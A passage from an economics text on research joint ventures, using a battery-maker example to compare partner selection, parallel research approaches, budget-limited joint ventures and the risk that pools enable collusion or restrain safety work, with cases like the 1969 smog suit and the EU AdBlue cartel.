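Firms differ in size and skill, which gives stronger firms a further reason to choose their partners carefully. In *Strategic Choice of Partners*, Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2000) adapted the 1992 model by Kamien and colleagues to two firms with different costs. The larger, lower-cost firm sells more batteries, so it gains more from each dollar of savings and does more research than its rival. Working separately therefore widens the cost gap between them, while a pool gives both firms the same savings and leaves the gap unchanged.

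The smaller firm can offer to pay more of the research bill, but this works only if a pool raises the two firms' combined profit. If the gap between the firms is wide enough, combined profit is higher when the larger firm takes most of the market, so no division of the bill would satisfy both.

To test this, Röller and colleagues studied 174 ventures registered in the United States from 1988 to 1994, comparing 20,942 pairs of companies, of which 502 were partners in a venture. Pairs with a larger gap in assets were less likely to be partners, after allowing for their industries, the number of members, their other ventures and changes in research spending. The estimate was about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2007) also concluded in *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS* that size differences discourage ventures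 and that sharing costs is an important reason to join one.

The pattern doesn't prove that large firms exclude small ones to protect their market position, because companies of similar size may just have more use for each other's research. Assets are also a poor measure of technical skill. Röller and colleagues divided the gap in assets by the logarithm of the number of members, so their measure depends partly on the size of the venture. Small companies were probably under-represented, although they argue that this would make their estimate conservative.

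Theory sometimes predicts that strong firms will join with weak ones. Lin found that large firms sometimes join each other and sometimes invite small firms instead. In *Endogenous Technology Sharing in R&D Intensive Industries* (2010), which models three unequal firms with complementary discoveries to share, either the two most efficient firms form a pool or all three do.

### A leader and two laggards

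This example shows what a leading firm weighs when deciding whether to join. The leader makes a battery for $100, and two laggards each make one for $115. No buyer will pay more than $190. Each firm is about to find a different way to save $6 per battery. Research costs are the same in every case, so the table omits them.

| Arrangement | Leader's unit cost | Each laggard's unit cost | Leader's profit | Each laggard's profit | Price |
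|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three work alone | $94 | $109 | 992 | 272 | $125.50 |
| The laggards pool without the leader | $94 | $103 | 812 | 380 | $122.50 |
| All three share new findings only | $82 | $97 | 1,190 | 380 | $116.50 |
| All three share everything they know | $82 | $82 | 729 | 729 | $109.00 |

If the pool covers only new findings, the leader is willing to join because it gains $12 of savings from the laggards and keeps its old advantage. The laggards each save another $6, but the leader's costs also fall, so they gain no sales and their profits stay the same.

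Sharing everything is best for customers and for the three firms' combined profit. But the leader would lose 83 compared with staying outside, so each laggard would have to pay it at least 42. Persuading the leader to give up the arrangement that covers only new findings would take at least 231 from each laggard, which they could afford because full disclosure would raise each one's profit by 349.

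The leader is harder to attract if it learns nothing from the laggards. Suppose all three firms share new findings, but the leader already knows what the laggards discover. Its unit cost stays at $94 while theirs falls to $97, and its profit drops to 650. To get the leader to join, each laggard would then have to pay it at least 81, and could pay up to 126.

If the laggards started $52 behind instead of $15, no payment could persuade the leader to disclose everything. The leader would earn 2,209 outside the laggards' pool, and each laggard would earn 1. After full disclosure, all three firms together would earn 2,187, less than the leader's earnings without it. The leader would rather wait for its competitors to drop out, as in Erkal and Minehart's race with costly research.

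With the original $15 gap, the leader could also pool with one laggard and exclude the other. If the two shared everything, they would earn 946 each, or 1,891 together before rounding, and the excluded firm would earn 95. The two laggards would earn 761 together as a pair. To stop every possible pair from leaving, a three-firm pool would have to earn at least half the sum of the three pairs' profits, or 2,271. With full disclosure it earns only 2,187, so even if the firms can pay each other, two of them could always earn more by leaving the third out. To prevent this, the pool would need binding membership terms or a rule against such exclusive deals.

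### What a pool must offer its strongest member

The strongest firm will join a pool only if it earns more inside than it would outside once the others have formed their own pool. In the example, the leader earns 992 when everyone works alone but only 812 when the weaker firms cooperate without it. The possibility of a separate pool can therefore make the leader more willing to join a joint one, if the weaker firms can make real progress by themselves.

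If the pool also wants the leader's existing knowledge, it has to tie the leader's reward to disclosure. A fixed reward for joining would let the leader collect it and keep its best methods secret. Licence fees avoid this if partners can tell what they have received and whether it works. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest another reward, letting the firm that discloses choose a direction for the pool's future research. They also expect firms that deal with each other repeatedly to disclose more, since a firm that helps its partners today can hope for their help later.

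A cheaper solution is to ask the leader to disclose less. The leader loses little by sharing research that wins few customers, such as the method for tracing battery fires. Its main worry is then that explaining the method would reveal how its batteries work. A pool could let it contribute test procedures and fire records while keeping its designs private, but the other members would have to trust tests they couldn't fully check.

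## Duplicated work and variety of approaches

Most of the models above measure how much research the firms do, but not which explanations for overheating they test. If nobody knows which explanation is right, the choice of approaches may matter more than the size of the budget.

### Trying several approaches at once

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled this choice for the US Air Force as part of a wider study at the research institute RAND. That study had concluded that running competing projects side by side may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. The case for doing so is clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. It also depends heavily on whether early work can resolve the uncertainty. According to a RAND summary of the paper,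 it may even be worthwhile to develop several complete systems and choose after testing them.

Suppose engineers have three ideas for preventing battery fires and exactly one will work. The first has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the second 30 and the third 20. Each takes a year to test and costs the same. Testing the first two at the same time finds the remedy 80 per cent of the time. Testing them one after the other gives the same chance and saves half the cost of a test on average, because half the time the first one works and the second test isn't needed. But 30 per cent of the time the remedy arrives a year late. Testing both at once is therefore better if a year's delay costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a test (0.5/0.3). A pool that doesn't pay for its neighbours' losses will underestimate the cost of delay, and may test ideas one at a time when it should test them at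 once.

Scherer (2011) returned to Nelson's question in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. It is worth supporting more approaches when the benefits of success are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed.

### How rivals choose their approaches

Suppose there is money for two teams, and rival firms split the prize if both succeed. A pool that coordinates the teams puts one on each of the two most promising ideas. Two rival firms with a team each may choose differently from the pool, because each wants the prize for itself.

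If one firm takes the first idea, the other can join it and expect half of 0.5, or 0.25 of the prize. The second idea offers 0.3, so the firms work on different ideas, as the pool would. But if the chances are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, joining the first firm is worth 0.35 and the second idea only 0.2, so both firms work on the first idea.

| Chances of the three ideas | Coordinating pool | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
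| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Tries the first two and succeeds 80% of the time | Try the first two and succeed 80% of the time |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Tries the first two and succeeds 90% of the time | Both try the first and succeed 70% of the time |

A firm that moved to the second idea would give up 0.15 of the prize, but its rival would gain 0.35 because it no longer had to share. Dasgupta and Maskin found the same problem in a more general model in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987). Two teams choose from a range of projects, and the closer their projects, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Society benefits only from the better result, and the winner takes the whole reward. A team that tries something different makes it more likely that one team succeeds when the other fails, but it isn't rewarded for the benefit to its rival. The rivals' projects therefore end up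 too similar.

Dasgupta and Maskin also found that rivals spend too much trying to avoid losing and, in many cases, take too much risk. Competition can therefore produce too much research on too few ideas. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* likewise concludes that uncertainty justifies some duplication but that competing firms may duplicate too much.

How much rivals duplicate each other's work depends on what a shared success is worth. If each firm gets a fraction s of the prize when both succeed, both choose the more promising of two ideas whenever s times its chance of success exceeds the other idea's chance. Firms that sell identical batteries and compete only on price earn nothing from a discovery they both have, so s is 0 and they always choose different ideas. Firms with separate customers and secret laboratories earn the full prize whether or not the other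 succeeds, so s is 1 and both always choose the more promising idea. A pool therefore adds the most variety where competition is weak.

When all firms publish their research and that research only reduces a common danger, a firm gains as much from a remedy another firm finds as from one it finds itself, so it has no reason to repeat the other's work. Separate firms then choose the right ideas, but they still do too little research.

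Duplication can also be worthwhile because a team working on the right idea may still fail through bad luck or poor execution. If that happens 40 per cent of the time, and three ideas have chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being right, two separate attempts at the first idea succeed 59 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for one attempt at each of the first two. A sensible joint pool would therefore duplicate work in this case too. Dasgupta and Maskin also distinguish a second discovery, which adds nothing, from independent confirmation of the first. A manufacturer about to change every battery it sells has good reason to pay for confirmation.

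Variety is worth much less if the firms keep their results secret. In the 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 case, one rival has the remedy 50 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, so the average battery has a 40 per cent chance of getting it. If both had worked on the first idea, the average would have been 50 per cent. The pool reaches 80 per cent for every battery because its teams try different ideas and share what they find.

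Rival pools can cover more ideas if each runs several teams. If two pools have two teams each and split the prize as before, one tests the first and second ideas and the other tests the first and third. Together they test all three ideas, but they test the first one twice. A joint pool could cover the same ideas with three teams.

### When firms are short of money

In *Research Joint Ventures*, Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler studied two firms with limited budgets, each of which pays interest at a rate r on anything it borrows. Exactly one of many equally likely research approaches will succeed, and some approaches cost more than others. In the research joint venture (RJV), the firms combine their budgets, choose approaches together, share the costs equally and both receive the result. They still compete for customers, so this is an RJV cartel.

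Line the approaches up from cheapest to dearest, and let C(θ) be the cost of the approach at position θ, between 0 and 1. If someone tries every approach up to θ, the chance of finding the right one is also θ. Write π(I,0) for the profit of a firm that alone has the innovation, π(0,I) for its rival's, π(I,I) for each firm's profit when both have it and π(0,0) when neither does. Separate firms then have two cut-offs:

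(1 + r)C(θ₁) = π(I,0) − π(0,0)

(1 + r)C(θ₂) = π(I,I) − π(0,I)

Both firms try the cheap approaches, up to θ₂. Only one firm tries each approach between θ₂ and θ₁, because the profit from catching up is too small to justify a second attempt. Neither firm tries any approach beyond θ₁.

The joint venture tries each approach only once. If it can pay from its own funds, it continues until

C(θ) = 2[π(I,I) − π(0,0)]

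If it has to borrow, it stops sooner, because the cost becomes (1 + r)C(θ). It may also stop exactly where its money runs out.

Whether the venture widens the search depends first on how hard the firms compete. Competition is "soft" if keeping the innovation from its rival is worth less to a firm than what that one firm gains when both improve together:

π(I,0) − π(I,I) < π(I,I) − π(0,0)

When competition is soft, a joint venture always tries more approaches than two separate firms would, even if money is plentiful and nothing leaks. Otherwise, it tries more only if the interest rate is high enough to limit how many approaches separate firms try, and the combined budget is large enough to cover everything the two firms would have tried separately. The venture then avoids borrowing by not paying for the same work twice.

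In the battery makers' case, suppose a battery costs $100 before any research, no one will pay more than $190, and a successful approach cuts the cost by $10. A maker that alone has the improvement gains 444 in profit, one that catches up gains 400, and the two gain 422 together if both move ahead. Suppose also that research with a chance of success θ costs C(θ) = 400θ/(1 − θ), so raising that chance from 50 to 51 per cent costs about 16. Joint research then widens the search only if the interest rate is above 5.3 per cent.

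| Case | Chance of success, separate firms | Chance of success, joint venture | Total research cost, separate firms | Total research cost, joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical products, 20% interest, budgets of 50 each | 48.1% | 51.4% | 130 | 83 |
| The same, but budgets of 20 each | 48.1% | 46.8% | 130 | 65 |
| Identical products, 2% interest, budgets of 50 each | 52.1% | 51.4% | 161 | 83 |
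| Products for mostly different buyers (s = 0.4), 20% interest, budgets of 50 each | 46.5% | 57.9% | 126 | 114 |

(In the last row, s again measures how far a rival's extra battery lowers the price of a firm's own.)

In the first row, the joint venture finds the remedy more often and spends over a third less. Brunner and colleagues prove more generally that when competition isn't soft, a venture that raises the chance of success never spends more than separate firms. A government that judged research pools by their spending would therefore count some of the best ones as failures.

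The second and third rows show the opposite result. When the joint budget is too small, the venture has to borrow too. When borrowing is cheap, separate firms aren't held back. In both cases the venture searches slightly less widely than separate firms would, because neither member can get ahead of the other. The firms may form it anyway. In the third row it raises their combined profit from 1,853 to 1,934, mainly by cutting research costs. Brunner and colleagues see this as some support for the European Commission's worry that joint research can reduce innovation.

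Even so, customers may not lose from a joint venture. In the third row, separate firms both have the remedy only 49.5 per cent of the time, but both always get it when a joint venture succeeds. *Research Joint Ventures* shows that customers always gain from a venture that raises the chance of success, and can gain from one that slightly lowers it.

Two further results in the paper affect the case for a pool. Leaks between separate firms strengthen it by discouraging those firms from searching. Licensing weakens it, because a firm that can sell its discovery to a rival has more reason to try expensive approaches alone. Evidence on the role of money is limited but fits the theory. Brunner and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sovinsky in which firms short of capital were more likely to join research ventures.

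### One pool or two

*Research Joint Ventures* also compares four firms in two competing ventures with four separate firms. Like a single venture of two firms, the competing ventures always widen the search if competition is fairly soft, and otherwise do so only if borrowing is expensive and budgets are large enough. This comparison leaves open whether one venture of all four firms would do better.

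The same equations can give the answer for the battery makers. If four makers have enough money of their own and the other figures stay the same, a single pool compares the cost of an approach with what all four gain if they all have the remedy. If there are two pools instead, each compares that cost with what its two members gain by getting ahead.

| Chance that someone finds the remedy | One pool of four | Two pools of two | Four separate firms |
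|---|---|---|---|
| Identical products | 43% | 56% | 47% |
| Products for mostly different buyers (s = 0.4) | 65% | 59% | 46% |

With identical products, two pools try the widest range of approaches. Both find the remedy about half the time, so even the average battery is more likely to get it than with one pool. When the products serve different buyers, getting ahead is worth less, and one pool searches more widely than two. Two pools also did better than one in the earlier case of a four-firm industry with identical products, if the laboratories were working through the same list of ideas. That result also holds when the choice is which projects to pursue rather than how much research to do.

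If the remedy only reduces a danger that all firms share, and everyone publishes, a single pool tries more approaches than two pools, just as it did more research in the earlier model.

### When the people in charge are wrong

These examples all assume that the pool knows the odds. In practice, a research director may dismiss the right approach too early. If that happens 30 per cent of the time, a single pool with one director misses the remedy at least 30 per cent of the time, however large its budget. If two pools have directors who judge independently, both directors dismiss the right approach only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

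Two directors rarely judge independently if they trained at the same universities and read the same journals, and AI laboratories may share assumptions in the same way. If m is the chance of a mistake and c the correlation between the directors' mistakes, the chance that both are wrong is

m² + c × m(1 − m)

| Correlation between the directors' mistakes | Chance that both dismiss the right approach |
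|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% |
| 1 | 30% |

A correlation of 0.5 between directors' choices halves the benefit of a second pool, and adding more pools doesn't recover the loss. If every director follows the same conventional view half the time and decides independently otherwise, three pools all miss the right approach 16.4 per cent of the time, and no number of pools can reduce that below 15 per cent. One director with a different background would help more than several with the usual background.

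Dividing the money can also make each pool less likely to succeed, even when it pursues the right approach. If a pool with the whole budget always succeeds once it pursues the right approach, it finds the remedy 70 per cent of the time. Two independent pools with half the budget each do better only if each would succeed at least 65 per cent of the time on the right approach. If the pools' choices of approach have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold rises to 72 per cent. Independent pools are therefore more valuable for problems that a small team can solve than for research that requires one very expensive facility.

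In addition, the second pool protects customers only if its discovery reaches them. With two independent pools, at least one pursues the right approach 91 per cent of the time, but any one firm's pool does so only 70 per cent of the time. The other 21 percentage points depend on the pools publishing, licensing or leaking what they find.

### Agreeing too early

Pool members can lose their independence just by reading each other's results. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, gives the example of research on stomach ulcers. Scientists had long debated whether acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a large study by Palmer found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't easily show the bacterium responsible. Warren and Marshall didn't revive the theory until the 1980s.

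In Zollman's simulations, researchers choose repeatedly between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. A run of bad luck can lead everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Researchers who each heard from only two others settled on the better method more often than researchers who all heard from each other, but they took longer. Zollman had already reported this trade-off in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007).

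Limited communication does help, but only in a narrow range of conditions. Zollman's two methods worked 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time, so they were very hard to tell apart. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) reran the simulations with other settings. With six researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, limited communication raised the success rate by only about 2 percentage points when the better method worked 51 per cent of the time. At 53 per cent, the advantage almost disappeared. It was larger when researchers collected less data. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing communication is poor advice in general, though they accept that a period of disagreement helps.

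For the battery makers, the answer may depend on the kind of evidence. Fires are rare, so comparing two remedies by counting fires in customers' homes is slow and error-prone, and six firms could easily agree on the wrong one. If they can compare the remedies with a laboratory test repeated thousands of times, they are much less likely to agree on the wrong one, and they might as well share the results at once.

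Results from experiments with people are also mixed. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six built up inventions step by step. Teams whose members saw everything failed to reach the most advanced inventions, while partly separated teams were much more likely to reach them. But Mason and Watts found that less connected groups generally did worse at solving problems.

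Wu and O'Connor also discuss a model in which a small group reads everyone's results but withholds its own. The rest of the community has less evidence, so it explores for longer. The small group learns from this exploration and reaches the truth more often, but the others don't share the benefit. A secretive pool alongside an open one could therefore increase variety, but mainly to the benefit of its own members.

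### One budget, several independent teams

An industry can keep some of this independence without splitting into rival pools. A joint pool can pay for two or more teams, let each choose its own approach, and share the results with every member. Japan's VLSI chip project, for example, had several laboratories work on the same problem. In the earlier example, a joint pool with two independent directors would pursue the right approach 91 per cent of the time, and all the members would get the remedy, not just those in one rival pool.

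Wu and O'Connor regard coordination by funding bodies as one of the more promising ways to maintain variety in science. A funder can spread its money over several topics without asking scientists to be stubborn or to stop talking to each other. But whoever controls the money can also end the disagreement. If one committee appoints both directors and reviews them every few months, the directors will probably come to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the 91 per cent falls to 80.5 per cent.

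Several rules could keep the teams' approaches distinct. Each director needs a fixed budget for several years and the right to spend it on ideas the committee dislikes. The teams can tell each other which ideas they are testing, to prevent accidental duplication, but hold back early results until an agreed date. They would still have to report any new danger immediately. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists several things that preserve variety in groups, including people's reluctance to change course, imperfect communication and sparse contacts. Fixed budgets and delayed sharing would deliberately create much the same conditions.

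The pool also has to reward its teams carefully. If it splits a prize between all the teams that succeed, they may all choose the idea with a 70 per cent chance, as the two rivals did. To get one team to try the second idea, the pool would have to pay each team less than 29 per cent of the full prize when both succeed with the first (0.2/0.7). A team that fails on an unlikely but sensible idea should also keep its funding, or directors will learn to choose the idea most likely to work.

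A team with an unpopular answer then has to persuade the others. In a simulation of group problem-solving, *Challenging the Consensus* finds that small numbers and pressure to conform both make it harder for a minority to spread a better solution. It also finds that the minority needs to agree among itself from the start. One sceptical engineer inside each team may therefore achieve less than a separate team of sceptics.

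The teams also have to stop working separately at some point. In Zollman's simulations, researchers who both heard little from each other and started with very strong beliefs often failed to agree. A pool could set a date on which the teams exchange all their data and an outside panel compares the remedies. Setting the date too early loses the benefit of independent work, and setting it too late means people keep buying batteries that could have been safer.

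Funding independent teams from one budget doesn't give members a reason to get ahead of each other. Two competing pools may therefore search more widely when the research can win customers, as they did for the four makers of identical batteries. That incentive is weak for work such as tracing the causes of fires, so little is lost by using a single budget with separate teams.

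## When a research pool works as a cartel

The earlier comparisons mostly assumed that members of a pool still compete for customers. But a pool can give them ways to stop competing. They can use their contacts to keep prices high, or agree that none of them will do more safety work than the others.

### How joint research can support high prices

Suppose two makers can each produce a battery for $100, and no one will pay more than $190. If they compete on quantity, batteries sell for $130 and each firm earns $900 a year. If they agree to hold back output, the price rises to $145 and each earns $1,012.50. A firm that breaks the agreement by selling more earns $1,139 for one year, and then both go back to competing.

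Cheating therefore gains a firm 126.6 once and costs it 112.5 in every later year. Write G for the gain, L for the yearly loss and δ for what a dollar of next year's profit is worth today. The agreement holds if

δ ≥ G/(G + L)

which here means that a dollar next year must be worth at least 53 cents now.

Suppose the two firms also have a research pool that saves each of them 100 a year, and that a firm that cheats on price loses its place in the pool. The yearly loss from cheating rises to 212.5, and the threshold drops to 37 cents. Joint research creates an asset that all members want to keep, so they can punish a cheat by taking it away. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) credits this idea to Martin (1995) and Cabral (2000). Like expulsion for free-riding, this threat fails if the pool publishes everything.

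A pool can also make collusion harder. Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, reports that prices may fall in Cabral's model, where partners cannot observe each other's research effort. The battery example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a member that neglects its research saves 150 before its partner finds out. A member that cheats on both research and price then gains 276.6, and the threshold rises to 57 cents. Two firms that value next year's dollar at 55 cents could hold the price at $145 without a pool. To keep the pool as well, they would have to cut the price to about $143.90 so that cheating is less tempting.

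Sharing research can also help firms collude by making their costs more alike, an effect that Duso and colleagues attribute to Miyagiwa (2009). Suppose one maker's unit cost is $100 and the other's is $115. If they compete, the cheaper producer earns $1,225. If they split the market equally, the cheaper producer earns at most $1,012.50, so it would refuse. They could still agree on an unequal split, but would have to settle the shares in secret. Once the pool brings both costs down to $100, both earn more by splitting the market equally than by competing.

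Research meetings also let competitors talk regularly. In one case Sovinsky describes, executives of memory-chip makers discussed prices at joint meetings. Samsung, Infineon, Hynix and Elpida pleaded guilty and paid more than $732 million in fines. The companies had also been partners in several research ventures, although this doesn't show that they fixed prices there. Cooper and Ross (2009) add that firms may use a joint venture to signal that they are willing to cooperate.

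Other models that Sovinsky reviews are less worrying. Lambertini, Poddar and Sasaki (2002) found that firms that develop a product jointly can find collusion harder to sustain. Levy (2012) found that limiting research ventures may do little to prevent unspoken collusion if firms can still share technology in other ways, such as licensing.

The size of the pool affects how much its members gain from collusion. The next table shows six battery makers that compete on quantity, each with a unit cost of $100.

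| What the six makers do | Price | Profit of each colluding maker | Profit of each competing maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compete | $112.90 | None collude | 165 |
| Three collude, three compete | $118.00 | 108 | 324 |
| Two groups of three each collude internally | $130.00 | 300 | None compete |
| All six collude | $145.00 | 338 | None compete |

Members of a pool of three earn more by competing with each other than by colluding, whatever the other pool does. If they hold back output, the outsiders sell more and take most of the benefit. In a consolidated pool there are no outsiders, so collusion doubles each member's profit. This is a strong argument for competing pools, as long as the pools don't collude with each other. The argument is weaker if the makers sell different products and compete on price, because outsiders then tend to raise their prices too, and even a small group can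 gain by colluding.

### Evidence from real ventures

Researchers rarely see secret price agreements, so Sovinsky looked for indirect evidence of them. In 1993 the US Justice Department made it easier for a company to escape prosecution by reporting a cartel. The first firm to come forward would now automatically receive amnesty if no investigation had begun, and could receive it even after one had. The amnesty also covered the firm's directors and employees. In 1994 the department extended leniency to individuals who reported on their own.

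These changes made collusion riskier without making joint research less useful. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the changes should not have affected whether they joined. Sovinsky tested this with ventures formed from 1986 to 2001, controlling for the firms' size and cash, the number of partners and expected changes in research spending.

| Industry | Average fall in the probability of joining a venture | Range |
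|---|---|---|
| Computers and semiconductors | 41% | 21% to 90% |
| Telecommunications | 34% | 20% to 94% |
| Petroleum refining | 33% | 24% to 54% |

These falls were from low starting points. In computer and electronics manufacturing as a whole, for example, a firm had about a 1 per cent chance of joining any particular venture open to it, and the new policy lowered that chance by about 0.3 percentage points. When Sovinsky combined firms from all industries, the fall was only 1.5 to 4 per cent, or 2 to 5.5 per cent for ventures between rivals. The petroleum results were often not statistically significant, perhaps because the data left out large state-owned producers.

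Several checks support the collusion explanation. The policy change had no significant effect on research spending or patents. In the computer industry, it discouraged firms most from joining ventures whose members held a large share of the market. When Sovinsky reran the analysis as if the policy had changed in other years, the fall in joining disappeared, except for a small effect in one broad telecommunications category. Congress widened the legal protection for joint ventures in 1993, which should have encouraged firms to join.

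But Sovinsky warns that the estimates may partly reflect the dot-com boom and the reorganisation of the telephone industry, which happened at about the same time as the change. Long-distance telephone companies remained more likely to join ventures with greater market power after the change. Some honest firms may also have become more cautious about meeting competitors once any employee could start an investigation.

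Duso and colleagues used market shares instead. The next table shows the reasoning for a case in which five of six battery makers form a pool.

| What the five members do | Members' combined market share | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Work separately and compete | 83% | $112.90 |
| Cut each member's unit cost by $10 and compete | 93% | $105.70 |
| Collude on output | 50% | $130.00 |
| Cut costs by $10 and collude | 58% | $126.70 |

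A pool that only reduces costs wins customers from outsiders. If its members collude, they sell less and outsiders sell more. When a pool reduces costs and its members also collude, a fall in their market share indicates that collusion has outweighed the savings and that customers are paying more.

Duso and colleagues applied this test to US firms from 1986 to 1999. On average, joining a venture had no significant effect on market share. Firms whose partners were not competitors gained 3.4 percentage points over three years. For firms in ventures with competitors, the change in share depended on how many of its competitors a firm met across all its ventures. Firms in the smallest quarter of these networks had no significant change, while those in the largest quarter lost 2.8 points. Duso and colleagues estimate that the loss begins once a firm's ventures connect it to about 18 per cent of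 its direct competitors. Of the 678 firms that ever joined a venture with a competitor, 198 passed that threshold.

Measuring networks this way matters because separate ventures can share members. In 1999, Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors through joint research, but never more than 5 in the same venture. The 18 per cent threshold doesn't settle whether six battery makers should form one pool or two, because even in a pool of three, each member would meet two of its five competitors, or 40 per cent.

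Market share could also fall because members of a large pool become complacent, do less research and fall behind outsiders. Duso and colleagues tried to rule out inefficiency by checking large networks of firms that don't compete with each other, and found that those networks gained market share. But such firms don't have the same reason to become complacent.

Neither study included price data, so neither proves that ventures raised prices. The market-share test also can't detect collusion in a consolidated pool, because its members have the whole market whether they collude or not. Together, the studies give good reason to suspect that some ventures between competitors helped them collude, but they don't show how often this happened or whether two pools would have prevented it.

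### Three agreements to hold back

Members of a pool can also harm the public without affecting prices. Sovinsky explains that US authorities mainly ask whether a research venture could let its members slow research or narrow its scope. Under guidelines they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024, the authorities rarely objected if at least three comparable independent research efforts remained outside the venture. If six battery makers formed a single pool, no independent efforts would remain, and if they formed two, each pool would have only one competitor.

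The US car industry's joint work on smog is an example of what worried the authorities. The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on cleaner exhausts, but in 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The suit accused them of hindering pollution controls as far back as 1953, Time reported in *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The companies had pooled patents under a 1955 cross-licensing agreement. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), the government alleged that they conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying other inventors' patents.

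The complaint alleged that in 1961 the companies agreed that cars sold outside California would not get a device to reduce crankcase fumes until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it a year earlier. It also alleged that in 1964 they told California they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. They installed them on the 1966 models after the state approved devices from independent suppliers, which showed the regulator that such controls were feasible.

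The companies settled without admitting guilt or paying a fine. According to *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (*Environmental Law Reporter*, 1982), the settlement barred them from sharing confidential emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. It therefore ruled out some useful exchanges along with the harmful agreement. No trial established how much delay the companies had caused. Plaintiffs in private lawsuits over the same conduct conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay (*In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1973).

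The cigarette companies pooled money rather than patents. In January 1954, soon after experiments showed that tobacco tar caused cancer in mice, most of the large US companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. It gave grants to outside scientists, and much of their work was genuine but had little to do with whether smoking causes disease. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had used the committee to keep the public in doubt about the harm from smoking, and that their lawyers had chosen some projects to help the companies in court.

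There is also evidence that the companies agreed to limit their own biological research. A 1968 memo by Helmut Wakeham, who ran research at Philip Morris, refers to a "gentleman's agreement" on such work inside the companies, and adds that some of them were apparently doing more of it anyway. The companies closed the Council after legal settlements in 1998, and Kessler ruled against them under racketeering law, not antitrust law. The Committee's history shows that a pool can spend large sums on research while avoiding the most important question. It is weak evidence of how an honest pool would behave, because public relations was central to the Committee from the start.

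The clearest official finding of restraint comes from Europe. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go longer between refills. In July 2021 the European Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 the companies had agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and had shared enough information to be sure that none of them would clean exhaust much better than the law required.

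All three companies admitted taking part. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price-fixing or market-sharing. The Commission told the companies it had no objection to some of their joint work, including a standard filler neck, quality standards for AdBlue and shared dosing software.

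The diesel case is evidence against relying on competing pools alone. The three groups made up only part of the world car industry, but they were each other's closest competitors for many buyers. An agreement among a few such firms can hold back safety work even when many others stay outside. Outsiders are a better safeguard if customers or regulators can easily compare their products, as happened in California.

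### When joint investment lowers safety

A pool can reduce safety work even if its members have no secret agreement. In 2017, Schinkel and Spiegel modeled firms that invest in making their products more sustainable before choosing how much to sell or what to charge. Customers will pay more for a more sustainable product. If the firms choose their investments jointly, they invest less and sell less, because they no longer invest to win customers from each other.

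Schinkel and Spiegel also found that firms invest more if they coordinate output but still compete on sustainability. Customers can gain from this when products are close substitutes and investment is cheap. Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022) suggest that a government wanting to use competition policy to promote sustainability should therefore allow agreements on output rather than investment. But their paper *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare* finds that output agreements that would benefit customers aren't profitable, so firms wouldn't make them.

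A simplified battery example shows why the type of agreement matters. Suppose that v units of safety raise what customers will pay for a battery by v dollars and cost the maker γv²/2. For two makers, firm i's price is

pᵢ = a + vᵢ − qᵢ − s·qⱼ

where qᵢ is its own output, qⱼ is its competitor's output and s measures how closely their products compete. The table uses a − A = 90, γ = 4 and s = 0.5.

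| What the two makers coordinate | Safety investment per firm (v) | Batteries per firm | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.7 | 40.3 | 1,393 | 2,436 |
| Safety investment only | 7.8 | 39.1 | 1,409 | 2,297 |
| Output only | 12.9 | 34.3 | 1,433 | 1,763 |

If customers will pay a dollar more for a safer battery, the firm's margin rises as much as if its costs had fallen by a dollar. A joint investment budget therefore reduces safety for the same reason it reduced cost-cutting research when spillovers were low. If the firms coordinate output, the one with the safer battery gets a larger share of the planned sales, so each invests more to win that share. Customers still lose in this example because the firms sell fewer batteries. The neighbours gain because the batteries are safer and there are fewer of them.

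These figures assume that each firm keeps its safety improvements to itself. If a fraction β of them leaks to the other firm, a joint budget raises investment once β exceeds s/2 (0.25 here), as it did for cost-cutting research. With β at 0.5, each firm would invest 9.8 alone and 13.2 under a joint budget. The warning therefore applies mainly to safety features that attract customers and are hard to copy.

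### Terms that allow sharing but not restraint

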